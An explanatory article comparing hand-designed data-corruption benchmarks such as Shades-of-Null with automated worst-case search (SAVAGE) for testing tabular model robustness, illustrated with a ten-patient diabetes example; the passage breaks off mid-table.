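# Do hand-designed data corruptions overstate model robustness? A comparison with automated worst-case search

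## What it means to test a model on corrupted data

Testing a machine-learning model on corrupted data means damaging a dataset on purpose and measuring how much worse the model does. Researchers do this because real data is damaged too: patients skip questions, clerks mistype, and some people never make it into the records. A robustness benchmark is a standard set of such corruptions, used to test different models and data-cleaning methods under the same conditions. In most benchmarks, people chose the corruptions by judgement. A newer approach uses a program to search for the corruptions that hurt a model most. The two approaches can give very different pictures of the same model's robustness.

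A model that predicts type 2 diabetes reached an F1 score of 0.95 (1 is perfect) on the India Diabetes dataset, a table of about 900 patients. Hand-designed corruption of 30% of the rows, taken from the Shades-of-Null benchmark, lowered the score to 0.87. When Zhu, Xu and colleagues used their search program, SAVAGE, to choose the corruption instead, still at 30%, the score fell to 0.36 (*Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption*, 2025).

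The 0.87 showed that the model handles the damage the benchmark's designers thought of. Whether it showed anything more depends on which rows the damage affects, at what stage it occurs, and whether the number is an average or a minimum. A table small enough to check by hand makes this easier to see.

### A clinic with ten patients

The patients below are invented.

| Patient | Age | Family history of diabetes | Diabetes |
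|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 52 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 66 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 38 | yes | no |
| 5 | 57 | no | yes |
| 6 | 29 | no | no |
| 7 | 41 | no | no |
| 8 | 48 | no | no |
| 9 | 63 | no | no |
| 10 | 71 | no | no |

The last column is the label, which the model has to predict. The other columns are features. A pipeline is the whole chain from the raw table to the predictions, and this clinic's pipeline is very simple. It starts with imputation, which means filling in missing values with estimates. Any blank under family history becomes "no", the more common answer. In training, the model groups patients by their family-history answer and predicts diabetes for a group if at least half of its patients have it. On the complete table, three of the four "yes" patients have diabetes and only one of the six "no" patients does, so the model predicts diabetes for "yes" and no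 diabetes for "no".

Now test it on ten new patients with exactly the same make-up. The model catches three of the four diabetics, misses one and raises one false alarm. F1 combines these counts (true positives TP, false positives FP, false negatives FN):

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN} = \frac{6}{6+1+1} = 0.75$$

Accuracy is simpler than F1, but it overstates a model's performance when one outcome is rare. *Still More Shades of Null* (Arif Khan, Herasymuk and colleagues, 2024), which presents the Shades-of-Null benchmark, therefore uses F1. On its bank-marketing data, where about 12% of the labels are positive, accuracy reached 0.89 but F1 was only 0.32.

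The other common score, AUC (area under the curve), is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen diabetic a higher risk than a randomly chosen healthy patient, with ties counting half. Random guessing scores 0.5. If the clinic's model uses the share of diabetics in each group as its risk estimate, its AUC is 0.79.

Three kinds of damage come up throughout the research. Missing values are blanks where a true answer exists. Label errors are wrong entries in the column the model learns from, as when a clerk wrongly marks patient 5 as healthy. Selection bias means that some kinds of record are left out more often than others. Zhu and colleagues give the example of a computer error in a gynaecological ward that drops some women's records. Selection bias is the hardest to spot from the table alone, because a lopsided table can be correct. In *A Catalog of Data Errors*, Bhadauria, Harmouch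 and colleagues (2026) point out that a complete breast-cancer dataset will still contain few men, so they treat bias as a hint of an error that someone has to judge in context.

A corruption pattern is a rule that specifies which records are damaged, in which column, how, and with what probability. In a loan example from Zhu and colleagues, the repayment outcome goes missing with 95% probability for minority applicants whose applications were rejected, and never for anyone else. The error budget is the largest share of rows that the pattern may damage. Zhu and colleagues count damaged rows, so a row with one missing value uses as much of the budget as a row with four.

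With a 30% budget, the clinic can lose three family-history answers. Suppose it loses those of patients 1, 2 and 3. Imputation turns all three into "no". The only remaining "yes" is patient 4, who is healthy, and the "no" group now has nine people, of whom four have diabetes. That is less than half, so the model classifies everyone as healthy and F1 drops from 0.75 to 0. The AUC falls to 0.21, well below guessing, because the model has learned to give people with a family history a lower risk than people without one.

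### Why a value is missing

Whether three blanks do this much harm depends on how they came about. In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin sorted the ways data can go missing into three categories, which most work on the subject still uses. $X$ denotes the true values in the table, $X_{\text{obs}}$ the part that stays visible, and $R$ the pattern of gaps.

**Missing completely at random (MCAR)** means that which entries are missing, $R$, does not depend on the data, $X$: $P(R \mid X) = P(R)$. For example, a scanner that occasionally garbles a form could produce such gaps. *Marformer* (2026), a paper on predicting missing values, notes that columns can still go missing at different rates, or even together, as long as nothing in the table influences which entries are missing.

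**Missing at random (MAR)**, a misleading name, means that whether a value is missing depends only on the observed values: $P(R \mid X) = P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. For example, if older patients skip the family-history question more often, skipping depends only on age, and the clinic has everyone's age, then among patients of the same age, whether someone skipped the question is unrelated to their true answer.

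**Missing not at random (MNAR)** covers all other cases, where $P(R \mid X) \neq P(R \mid X_{\text{obs}})$. Typically, the value itself makes it more likely to be missing, as when patients with diabetic parents prefer not to say so. An imputation method that learns from the observed answers then learns from a sample in which these patients are underrepresented.

Label-dependent missingness, where a feature goes missing more often for one outcome than for the other, sits awkwardly in this scheme. Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that MAR and MNAR are always relative to a chosen set of variables. Suppose diabetics leave the family-history question blank more often, whatever their answer would have been. The training table has everyone's diagnosis, so for an analysis that includes the diagnosis column the gaps are MAR.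 An imputation method that also has to work on new patients can't use that column, because nobody knows their diagnosis yet. Relative to the features alone, the same gaps are MNAR, since diabetics more often have a family history. (The pattern that wrecked the clinic's model depends on the hidden answer as well as the diagnosis, so it is MNAR either way.)

### When the damage happens, and who causes it

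The clinic lost some of its training data. It could also lose data about the new patients it wants predictions for; *missForestPredict*, a paper on imputation for prediction, mentions measuring devices that fail to record or transmit. If the pipeline handles each new patient separately, blanks in 30% of the new records can change at most 30% of the predictions. Damage to training data has no such limit, because it changes the model itself. Three blanks in the clinic's training table changed the prediction for every future patient with a family history, including those with complete records.

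Studies differ in whether they corrupt the training data, the test data, or both, which makes their results hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues corrupt only the training data unless they state otherwise. Arif Khan and colleagues corrupt both, sometimes by different mechanisms, to imitate a change after the model is deployed. Image researchers usually train on clean images and corrupt only the test images.

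Damage can also be deliberate. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes poisoning attacks, in which someone tampers with the training data or the model, from evasion attacks, in which someone alters the inputs of a finished model. A search for harmful corruption patterns is easy to mistake for poisoning research because it uses the attacker's method, but its constraints are different. A poisoner wants to avoid detection and doesn't care whether the changes look like an ordinary data fault, while Zhu and colleagues look for rules that a person can read and judge as a plausible accident. "Adversarial" in their title describes how they find the damage, and they don't claim that anyone would inflict it on purpose.

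The EU's AI Act draws a similar line. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) covers attempts by outsiders to manipulate a system, including data poisoning (European Commission, *Article 15*). These rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Article 15(4) doesn't specify whether resilience means doing well on average or in the worst case, and the outcome for the ten patients depends on which is meant.

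### Averages and minima

Because patterns involve chance, the same pattern damages different rows each time it runs. So the sensible thing to attach to a pattern $c$ is its expected score,

$$s(c) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Psi\big(\mathcal{A}(c(D_{\text{train}})),\, D_{\text{test}}\big)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the pipeline, which turns damaged training data into a model, and $\Psi$ is the score of that model on the test data. When someone reports "the" score under 30% damage, they could mean any of these:

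- the score under random damage, $s(c_{\text{rand}})$, where $c_{\text{rand}}$ picks rows without looking at them;
- the average over a fixed list $L$ of patterns, $\frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{c \in L} s(c)$;
- the minimum over a set $M$ of allowed patterns, $\min_{c \in M} s(c)$.

The clinic is small enough to work them all out. Each pattern below blanks three family-history answers in the training table.

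| Whose answers go missing | Expected F1 |
|---|---|
| Nobody's (clean data) | 0.75 |
| Any three patients, at random | 0.74 |
| The three patients over 60 | 0.75 |
| Three of the four with a family history, at random | 0.56 |
| The three with both a family history and diabetes | 0 |

Random damage is almost harmless, since 119 of the 120 ways to pick three patients out of ten leave the model's predictions unchanged. A designer who thought of age and of reluctance to disclose would include the two middle patterns in the test and get an average of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.56. Neither number shows that the result can fall to zero, which requires a rule that also uses the diagnosis.

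In a real table, the bad combinations are far rarer, and repeating random damage doesn't find them. Zhu and colleagues corrupted the data at random 100 times and kept the worst result. The AUC of a logistic regression, a standard simple classifier, stayed at 0.85 whether they allowed damage to 10%, 30% or 50% of the data. When they searched for harmful patterns instead, the AUC was 0.58, 0.46 and 0.42 respectively.

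The average is still the right measure for someone who wants to know how a model will do on typical corrupted data. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, which introduced the image benchmark ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) deliberately define corruption robustness as an average, $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}[P(f(c(x)) = y)]$. This is the accuracy of a classifier $f$ over corruptions $c$ drawn roughly as often as they occur in the world. They contrast it with adversarial robustness, a minimum over small changes tailored to the classifier. But an average over a hand-made list gives each corruption the weight its designers chose, which may not match how often it occurs. If gaps in real data mostly follow a rule that isn't on the list, the average doesn't measure how the model will do on that data.

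*Probabilistically Robust Learning*, a 2022 paper that forms part of *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), proposes a middle course in which a model must withstand most of the allowed damage but may fail on a small fraction of it. The clinic's model, which survives 119 choices out of 120, would pass easily. That result is reassuring if a faulty scanner causes the gaps, but it is worthless if some routine in the clinic keeps producing the one choice the model fails on.

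### A gap that has to be there

If every pattern on the hand-made list $L$ is also in the larger set $M$ that a search may draw on, then

$$\min_{c \in M} s(c) \;\le\; \min_{c \in L} s(c).$$

The worst pattern in $L$ is also in $M$, so the minimum over $M$ can't be higher than the minimum over $L$. The average over $L$ can't be lower than the minimum over $L$, so a benchmark that reports averages can be even further from the worst case. We should therefore expect, before running any experiments, that the search will find something worse than the benchmark did.

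This argument holds only if the pipeline, test data, budget and score are the same and the search reaches the minimum. A search program tries only a small part of $M$ and could miss a bad pattern that a person had written down. The hand-designed patterns may also fall outside the set being searched. Zhu and colleagues restrict their search to damage in one column at a time, while the diabetes patterns of Arif Khan and colleagues spread the blanks over up to four. The fall from 0.87 to 0.36 is therefore an empirical finding and not a logical necessity, though its direction is hardly surprising.

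Logic alone doesn't determine the size of the gap, since a drop from 0.87 to 0.85 would satisfy the inequality just as well as a drop to 0.36. It also doesn't establish whether the pattern found by the search could happen. For the ten patients, a possible cause is that the clinic sends diabetics with a family history to a specialist unit, which keeps that part of the file. Someone who knows the clinic would have to say whether it does this.

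Even a large, plausible gap may not change a decision. Suppose the clinic is choosing between two imputation methods. If the worst pattern lowers F1 by 0.3 for both, the clinic picks the same method as before but trusts it less. If the pattern lowers F1 by 0.4 for the current favourite and 0.05 for the other, the clinic may well have been about to pick the wrong one.

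## How hand-designed corruption patterns are chosen

Shades-of-Null is meant for decisions like the clinic's about which imputation method to use. Arif Khan and colleagues built it to compare methods in situations that could plausibly arise in lending, hiring, university admissions and healthcare. They don't present its patterns as the worst a model could encounter. The benchmark responded to earlier studies of missing data and fairness, most of which deleted values from randomly chosen rows in one of two widely used datasets, on criminal reoffending and on incomes. In real data, missing values tend to cluster among particular people. For example, a woman who suspects an employer of underpaying women has a reason to leave her current salary off the form that most men applying for the same job don't have.

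Martínez-Plumed and colleagues had already traced gaps to social causes such as unequal access and people's reluctance to report on themselves. Arif Khan and colleagues adopted a similar method.

### From a complete table to a set of rates

Measuring an imputer's error requires the true values, as Pereira et al. (2024) point out, so researchers usually take a complete table and hide part of it. Arif Khan and colleagues also knew of no dataset with documented natural gaps of the kinds they wanted to study, so they used seven complete tables. The India Diabetes table comes from a questionnaire with 952 participants, but the experiments use only 905, presumably because the other 47 left something blank.

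Next, the designers use two measures to help pick the columns to damage. Spearman correlation compares two columns by rank order and runs from −1 to 1; here it shows how closely a feature rises and falls with the label. Feature importance estimates how much a trained model relies on a column. Columns with high scores are candidates, because deleting values from a column the model barely uses would test very little. The column must also be one that people might leave blank. The designers expect blood pressure to be on file for everyone, so they leave it intact, but patients may well not report their family history or exercise. The designers choose four of the 17 features: family history of diabetes, regular use of medicine, physical activity and sound sleep. The rest of the table stays complete in every scenario.

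The designers then decide who loses more values. Each dataset has a disadvantaged group, such as women in the diabetes data, non-White applicants in a law-school dataset, and people aged 25 or under in a German credit dataset. These groups get more gaps wherever their numbers allow it, to imitate unequal access, distrust and unfair procedures. What remains is to set the rates. For the diabetes data at a 30% error rate they are:

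| Mechanism | Column losing values | Depends on | Higher rate | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAR | all four | nothing | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MAR | family history, regular medicine | sex | 0.20 (women) | 0.10 (men) |
| MAR | physical activity, sound sleep | age | 0.20 (40 and over) | 0.10 (under 40) |
| MNAR | family history | its own value | 0.25 (yes) | 0.05 (no) |
| MNAR | regular medicine | its own value | 0.20 (yes) | 0.10 (no) |
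| MNAR | physical activity | its own value | 0.25 (none or under half an hour) | 0.05 (more) |
| MNAR | sound sleep | its own value | 0.20 (under 5 hours) | 0.10 (5 hours or more) |

The direction of each difference has a rationale. The sizes are round numbers that the designers set by judgement.

The rates are also hard to interpret. Arif Khan and colleagues label them as conditional probabilities, so 0.20 for women should mean that each woman has a one-in-five chance of a missing family-history answer. Women make up 38% of the participants, so on this reading only about 14% of the answers go missing, which doesn't explain the 30%. But outside the MCAR rows, the two rates in every pair add up to exactly 0.30 in all seven datasets. There is no reason to expect this of conditional probabilities, but it makes sense if the rates are shares of the whole table, with 20% of all rows belonging to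 women whose answers are removed and 10% to men whose answers are removed.

Two unusual rates also suggest that each rate is a share of all rows, not of the affected group. Non-White applicants make up 15.9% of the law-school data, and their rate under the rule that depends on race is 0.15. People aged 25 or under make up 19% of the German credit data, and their rate is 0.18. Each rate is just below the group's share of the data, which is the highest that a share of all rows could be. If this reading is right, the diabetes rule removes the family history of 53% of the women and 16% of the men, considerably more than 20% and 10%.

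Overlap between gaps in different columns also makes the error budget harder to match. Arif Khan and colleagues describe training sets in which 30% of the rows have gaps. If four columns each lost 30% of their values independently, 76% of the rows would have at least one gap ($1 - 0.7^4$), so either the gaps must overlap heavily or the per-column rates must be below 30%.

### What the rules leave out

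The diagnosis influences which columns are chosen, through the correlations, but none of these rules uses it to decide whose values go missing. Under the MAR rule, a diabetic woman and a healthy woman have the same chance of having their family history removed. Missingness is still weakly linked to the diagnosis, because diabetes is somewhat more common among the women in this dataset (32.1%) than among the men (27.2%). If the rates are as labelled, family history goes missing for 14.2% of diabetics and 13.6% of healthy participants. If the rates are shares of the table, the figures are 31.5% and 29.4%. Either way, the model trains on data in which the gaps are almost unrelated to the diagnosis it has to predict.

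The MNAR rule for family history comes closer to the dangerous case, since diabetics are more likely to have a family history and so to lose that answer. But it removes the answers of healthy people with a family history just as often. In the ten-patient clinic, the model fails only if patients 1, 2 and 3 all lose their answers. If each has a 0.25 chance, that happens about once in 64 runs ($0.25^3$), and the average F1 falls from 0.75 to 0.74. On a harsher reading of the rule, an average of 2.5 of the four patients with a family history lose the answer, and the model fails in about a quarter of the runs.

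Each rule also depends on just one column, so none targets, say, women over 40 who take regular medicine, although a real form might well have a section that only they have to fill in. When Zhu and colleagues re-tested the diabetes setting, they let their search combine several columns and use the label.

Shades-of-Null is typical in this respect. Pereira et al. write that existing ways of simulating MNAR data are rather limited and mostly imitate cases where a value's absence depends on that value alone. The four MNAR rules above have this form.

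The benchmark is about imputation, so it does not include label errors or selection bias. Arif Khan and colleagues also exclude hidden missing values, which look like answers. Their example is a job application form that has "AL" selected by default, so an applicant who skips the question seems to have chosen it.

### Ten scenarios and 29,736 pipelines

Three mechanisms for the training data and three for the test data give nine combinations. In three, the mechanism is the same in training and testing. In the other six it changes, which Arif Khan and colleagues call missingness shift. This could happen if a clinic trains a model on old paper records and then moves to an online form. The tenth scenario mixes all three mechanisms, at 10% each, in both training and test data.

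Arif Khan and colleagues ran these scenarios with 15 imputation techniques, seven datasets and six types of model, in 29,736 pipelines. The techniques range from deleting incomplete rows or filling in the median to training neural networks. Each pipeline took between 3 minutes and 16.5 hours.

No technique was best in every case. Three techniques that train a model to predict the missing values generally had the highest F1: miss-forest, which uses random forests, and the neural-network methods datawig and auto-ml. A newer method, nomi, was close behind. Filling in the median or the most common answer was often competitive, for instance under MAR. Deleting incomplete rows did worst, lowering F1 by up to 0.1 on the diabetes data under MNAR. Two techniques designed for MNAR data did no better on it than the other leading methods. Running time may matter to practitioners as much as these differences.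 On the largest dataset, auto-ml took about 29 hours to train and nomi about six minutes, with similar accuracy, while filling in the median took under a second.

On the diabetes data, the imputers' F1 scores for recovering the missing categorical answers ranged from near 0 to near 1, yet the models trained on their output all scored high. Arif Khan and colleagues explain this by saying that strong learners can compensate for poor imputation. These patterns also barely separate good imputers from bad ones on this dataset, at least by the model's F1, because a model that does equally well with the right answers and with a placeholder doesn't need the answers that were removed.

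The same caution applies to the benchmark's main robustness finding. Using a random forest on the diabetes data, Arif Khan and colleagues raised the missing share of the training data from 10% to 50%. F1 fell by about 10% when they deleted incomplete rows and by about 5% with nearly all the other techniques, which they call "generally robust to higher training missingness rates". They varied the amount of missing data and used three rules for where the gaps fell. They also found that gaps in the test data lower F1 more than gaps in the training data. That is consistent with missingness patterns that reduce the training data without distorting what the model learns from it. The reverse was true in the ten-patient clinic.

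Under missingness shift, F1 held up reasonably well, and miss-forest was robust to changes in both the rate and the mechanism, but fairness was less stable. Arif Khan and colleagues mainly measure fairness as the model's true positive rate for disadvantaged people minus its rate for everyone else. When training and test data had the same kind of missingness, most imputers roughly preserved the difference that the model had on clean data. When the missingness changed, the difference varied with no consistent trend. With MCAR missing values in training, for example, miss-forest preserved fairness when the missing rates in training and testing matched and made it worse when they didn't. With MAR missing values in training, the opposite happened. An imputer that looks fair during development may therefore stop being fair when the organisation changes how it collects data. A test with a single,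 constant mechanism would have missed this, so the benchmark's variety is useful even without a search.

The gaps are synthetic, which Arif Khan and colleagues name as a key limitation. They assume that the original tables already contain some unknown errors and that the added gaps only make the data worse. If so, the measured losses probably understate the loss relative to error-free data.

### How other tools choose the damage

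Most tools for corrupting tables offer the same three ways to choose rows: at random, by the values in another column, or by the value to be corrupted. They differ more in where their list of errors comes from. Schelter, Rukat and Biessmann based the errors in their software library, *JENGA* (2021), on faults in working systems. In one case they encountered, an engineer replaced missing ages with zero and the model treated those people as toddlers. A user of the library names a column, a share of rows and one of the three rules. The library can then blank the values, swap them with another column, add noise, or multiply them by 10, 100 or 1000, which imitates errors such as recording milliseconds where the model expects seconds. It corrupts only the test data, so it can show how a trained model handles bad inputs but not how bad records affect training.

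Schelter and his co-authors tested an income model and found that missing values for marital status did the most harm, while missing values for employer type did almost no harm. For marital status, values missing not at random (MNAR) seemed easier to handle than the other two kinds of missing values. Including MNAR values therefore doesn't by itself make a benchmark hard.

CleanML, an earlier benchmark, mostly avoids the need to choose corruption patterns. Maurino (2026) writes in *Measuring the Sensitivity of Classification Models with the Error Sensitivity Profile* that it evaluates cleaning algorithms on real-world datasets that are already dirty. The errors are therefore realistic by definition, but the experimenter can't vary them freely. Zhu and colleagues list CleanML among benchmarks that typically inject simple faults, which seems to conflict with Maurino's description. They also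 list Shades-of-Null there, although they mark both it and *JENGA* as having targeted errors in their own comparison table.

*REIN* (2023), by Abdelaal, Hammacher and Schoening, covers 38 methods for detecting and repairing errors, and examines whether a given model needs data cleaning at all. Zhu and colleagues classify both REIN and CleanML as benchmarks without targeted errors. Arif Khan and colleagues, who used REIN as their main point of comparison, praise it but found a serious flaw in its code. The code fitted the imputers to the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data, so the imputers were fitted partly to the records later used to test the models. This kind of leak tends to make imputers look better than they are, whatever the corruption pattern.

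Newer tools cover more patterns. *MVIAnalyzer* (Restat, Tejkl and Störl, 2025) uses a fixed grid of 60 cases, which combines four layouts of gaps with the three mechanisms and five missing rates from 10% to 90%. The gaps can fall in one column, in several columns together, in a growing run of columns (as when people drop out of a long study), or at scattered positions. The label is never corrupted. The grid guards against the common habit of testing only MCAR, but it covers the textbook categories evenly and doesn't indicate which of the 60 cases will occur in a hospital's or a bank's data.

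*MissMecha* (Zhou, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) offers 17 ready-made rules for removing values: three for MCAR, eight for MAR and six for MNAR. Some use the label, but the summary suggests that in at least one, the label only helps to choose the columns that determine which values disappear. The rule chooses columns that carry a lot of information about the label. Shades-of-Null uses correlation with the label for a similar purpose. This is different from a rule under which a patient's own diagnosis makes a missing value more likely. Users can add such a rule themselves if they think of it.

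Maurino's study matters here for another reason, because it bears on whether correlation and importance are good guides to the columns worth damaging. Using a tool suite called Dirtify, Maurino corrupted the training data of an online-shopping dataset, one column at a time or in groups of correlated columns, at error rates from 0% to 80%. The Error Sensitivity Profile describes the resulting curve of score against error rate by its overall trend, by the slopes of its segments and by the average loss

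$$\text{AEPC} = \frac{\int_0^{e_{\max}} (p(e) - p_0)\, de}{p_0 \cdot e_{\max}},$$

where $p(e)$ is the score at error rate $e$, $p_0$ the score on clean data and $e_{\max}$ the highest error rate tested. A value of −0.10 means that the model lost 10% of its clean score on average.

Maurino trained 21,840 models across 728 combinations of error type, damaged columns and classifier. Only 44 combinations, about 6%, showed a statistically significant change of more than 5% on this measure. The two most important columns each appear in six of these, so importance is somewhat useful as a guide. But damage to the month of the visit, or to whether it fell on a weekend, could also affect performance significantly, and a designer choosing columns by importance would have left those two out. Maurino concludes that simple correlations with the label don't always predict the harm.

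This is only suggestive evidence against the Shades-of-Null procedure. The errors in single columns were noise and outliers, not missing values, and 34 of the 44 combinations involved the same classifier, a linear model trained by stochastic gradient descent with default settings. The result may reflect that model more than the columns. The other 684 combinations suggest that most corruptions a person would think to try do little harm, even at high rates.

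### The case for designing damage by hand

A hand-designed pattern has a known meaning before it is tested on a model. For example, a nurse can confirm or dispute that patients with diabetic relatives are less likely to report them, and if a model does badly under that pattern, the clinic can reword its question about family history. A pattern found by automated search has to be interpreted afterwards, and it may have no clear explanation. The round error rates in hand-designed patterns are a weakness, but error generators learned from real errors could supply the rates instead.

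Hand-designed corruptions can also depend on the label. One of Maurino's tests duplicates only the records of visitors who bought nothing, a rule that depends entirely on the label. Shades-of-Null could have included a rule in which diabetics skip the family-history question more often, so the omission is a weakness of this particular list. The more general worry is that any list includes only the corruptions its designers thought of, and a reader can't tell from the scores what is missing.

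Fixed patterns are also easy to repeat. Zhou and colleagues complain that most studies of missing data simulate gaps with their own rates and assumptions, so nobody can compare the results. A published rule with a fixed random seed gives every team the same gaps. Public code also lets outsiders find mistakes, as they did with the leak in *REIN*.

Computing time matters at the scale of these benchmarks. Testing a model on one pattern takes one training run per repetition, while a search retrains the pipeline for every candidate pattern. Trying 100 candidates for each of the 29,736 pipelines in Shades-of-Null would take almost three million runs, some of them 16.5 hours long.

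The best argument for using hand-designed patterns to compare imputers is probably that every imputer gets the same gaps, so a consistent difference between their scores comes from the imputers. If a worst-case search is run separately against each imputer, the gaps differ, and the imputer with the lower score may be weaker or the search against it may just have been luckier. Reusing one imputer's worst pattern on the others doesn't fix this, because the search targeted that imputer's weaknesses and the pattern may miss theirs.

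## How to search for the most harmful pattern

Before a program can choose the damage, someone has to turn the designer's decisions into quantities it can vary. Zhu and colleagues did this in SAVAGE (Sensitivity Analysis Via Automatic Generation of Errors), which chooses which column to damage, whose records to damage and how heavily. Treating the pipeline as a black box, it damages the training table, runs the whole pipeline, and uses the resulting score to pick the next damage to try. Users can leave every choice to the program, restrict it to one type of error such as missing values, or fix the columns involved and let it set only the numerical parameters.

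### How SAVAGE describes a pattern

A dependency graph shows which columns influence the damage to a given column. In a loan dataset, one node represents the true repayment outcome, $Y$, and another represents the outcome in the damaged table, $Y^*$. An arrow from the applicant's demographic group to $Y^*$ means that the damage depends on the group. The arrows describe only how errors arise, so one can draw the graph without knowing whether employment affects repayment.

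The graph can also contain noise variables, which are random numbers drawn separately for each row, so that a rule can affect only some members of a group. To represent selection bias, the graph can include a selection indicator, $S$, which determines whether a row stays in the table. No arrow may lead out of a damaged column, so an error in one column can't cause an error in another. This excludes some real faults, such as a missing postcode that leaves the region blank too, unless both errors depend on the same clean column or the same noise variable.

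The graph shows which columns matter, but not how. A corruption template supplies the rule and leaves its parameters open. For missing loan outcomes, Zhu and colleagues use a template equivalent to

$$Y^* = \begin{cases} \bot & \text{if } D = d,\; Y = y \text{ and } N_Y \le p_Y \\ Y & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\bot$ marks a missing value, $D$ is the demographic group and $N_Y$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The three parameters are the group $d$, the outcome $y$ and the probability $p_Y$. Setting them to "minority", "rejected" and 0.95 produces the 95% rule of the loan example. A rejected minority applicant whose random number is 0.40 loses the repayment record, and one whose number is 0.97 keeps it.

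In general, the condition that picks out the affected rows is a set of ranges joined by "and":

$$\phi(t) = \bigwedge_{A} \big(l_A \le t[A] \le u_A\big)$$

Here $t[A]$ is the value of row $t$ in column $A$, and the limits $l_A$ and $u_A$ are also parameters. Equal limits require an exact match. This form can select women aged 40 to 60, but it can't select a group made up of everyone under 20 or over 70, because each column gets a single unbroken range. The restriction rules out some patterns but keeps the rest short enough to read.

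Small changes to the template produce the other types of error. Replacing $\bot$ with $1 - Y$ flips a yes/no label, and setting $S$ to 0 drops the row. A graph can also combine error types. In an example about predictive policing, the recorded crime label is wrong more often for some groups, and police patrols determine which neighbourhoods appear in the data. SAVAGE's search covers only one column and one type of error at a time, so it would not find a rule that both blanks and mislabels the same patients' records, although SAVAGE could describe one.

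Users can add their own constraints, such as limits on the parameters or on which columns may appear together. The most important is the error budget, which caps the expected number of damaged rows. A budget of 300 rows can blank every value in a group of 300 or half the values in a group of 600, so the search has to trade group size against severity. A single run may go slightly over the budget because the cap applies to the expected number.

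### What the search minimises

The target is the allowed pattern with the lowest expected score $s(c)$:

$$c^\dagger = \arg\min_{c \in M}\; s(c)$$

The score $\Psi$ can be F1, AUC or a fairness measure, and the worst pattern for one may not be the worst for another. SAVAGE divides the problem in two. An outer search chooses the set of columns $G$ that the rule depends on, and an inner search chooses the thresholds and probabilities $\theta$ for that set:

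$$\min_{G}\; \min_{\theta}\; \Psi\big(\mathcal{A}(c_{G,\theta}(D_{\text{train}})),\, D_{\text{test}}\big)$$

The second formula has $\Psi$ in place of the expected score. Zhu and colleagues call this a heuristic choice: they run each setting once instead of averaging several runs, and rely on an inner search that tolerates some noise. This saves a great deal of time, but one run can mislead. Suppose the ten-patient clinic loses each of its four "yes" answers on family history with probability 0.75. F1 is then 0 in 42% of runs and 0.75 in the rest, and no single run reveals that the average is 0.43. In a table with thousands of rows, such luck mostly evens out. SAVAGE also reruns the best setting for each set of columns before comparing the sets, which removes some more of it. (Every run uses the same test data, which creates a separate risk of overfitting.)

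### Choosing the columns

In a table with 17 columns, a rule can depend on any of 131,071 sets of columns, not counting the choice of thresholds. SAVAGE explores these sets with beam search. It starts with every rule that uses one column, tunes each, and keeps the few that do the most harm. It then extends each of these rules by one column, trying every column the rule doesn't already use, tunes the longer rules, and again keeps the most harmful. The search stops when a round fails to increase the harm or when the rules reach a maximum length. If it keeps only one rule per round, three rounds on 17 columns require tuning rules for 48 sets of columns (17 + 16 + 15).

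The clinic example is small enough to work through by hand. The search has a budget of three answers to delete from the family history column, and it keeps one rule per round. As before, blanks become "no", and the model fails only if patients 1, 2 and 3 all lose their answers. For clarity, the table shows exact averages, whereas SAVAGE would have the results of single runs.

| Round | Columns in the rule | Most harmful rule | Probability of a blank | Expected F1 |
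|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | aged 44 to 70 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 1 | Family history | "yes" | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 1 | Diagnosis | diabetic | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | Family history and age | "yes", aged 45 or over | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Family history and diagnosis | "yes", diabetic | 1.00 | 0 |

An age range that covers patients 1, 2 and 3 also covers three other people, so the budget allows a probability of only 0.5. All three patients' answers then go missing together in one run out of eight. The other two single-column rules each cover four people and tie. Suppose the search keeps the rule on family history. In the second round, either extension of that rule narrows the group to exactly patients 1, 2 and 3, and the search ends because F1 falls to 0, its lowest possible value.

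The rule with the age limit is easy to miss by eye. Of the four patients with a family history, patient 4 is both the only healthy one and the youngest, so age separates these patients in the same way as the diagnosis. A rule doesn't have to use the diagnosis to make the model collapse. This is a coincidence in a table of ten rows, but in real tables many columns are correlated with the label and could partly stand in for it.

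Beam search can fail when two columns cause no harm alone but a lot together. The search drops both in the first round, so it never tries the pair. Keeping more rules per round reduces this risk but increases the running time proportionally.

### Setting the thresholds and probabilities

The age limits and probabilities in the clinic's table came from working out every case, which is impossible for a real pipeline. SAVAGE instead searches for such values with the Tree-structured Parzen Estimator (TPE). *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (Bergstra, Bardenet and colleagues, 2011) introduced TPE to find the neural network settings, such as the learning rate, that give the lowest error. SAVAGE uses it to find the lowest score, which here means the most damage.

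TPE first tries some settings at random and sorts them by result. It puts the most harmful share, $\gamma$, in one group and the rest in another, and then estimates how densely each group covers the range of settings by placing a small bell curve on every past trial and adding the curves up. If $h(\theta)$ is the density of the harmful trials and $m(\theta)$ that of the milder ones, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a new setting will be harmful:

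$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \theta) = \frac{\gamma\, h(\theta)}{\gamma\, h(\theta) + (1-\gamma)\, m(\theta)}$$

This chance rises with the ratio $h(\theta)/m(\theta)$, so TPE draws a batch of candidates from the harmful density and tries the one with the highest ratio. It adds the result to the list of trials and repeats. Bergstra and colleagues started with 30 random trials, used $\gamma = 0.15$ and drew 100 candidates per round.

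Take the clinic's age rule and tune only its lower limit, with the upper limit at 70 and the probability as high as the budget allows. Suppose the random trials are 25, 32, 40 and 55. Their expected F1 scores are 0.72, 0.71, 0.69 and 0.75, so the limit of 40 forms the harmful group by itself. With bell curves that have a standard deviation of five years, three candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate lower limit | $h/m$ | Expected F1 if tried |
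|---|---|---|
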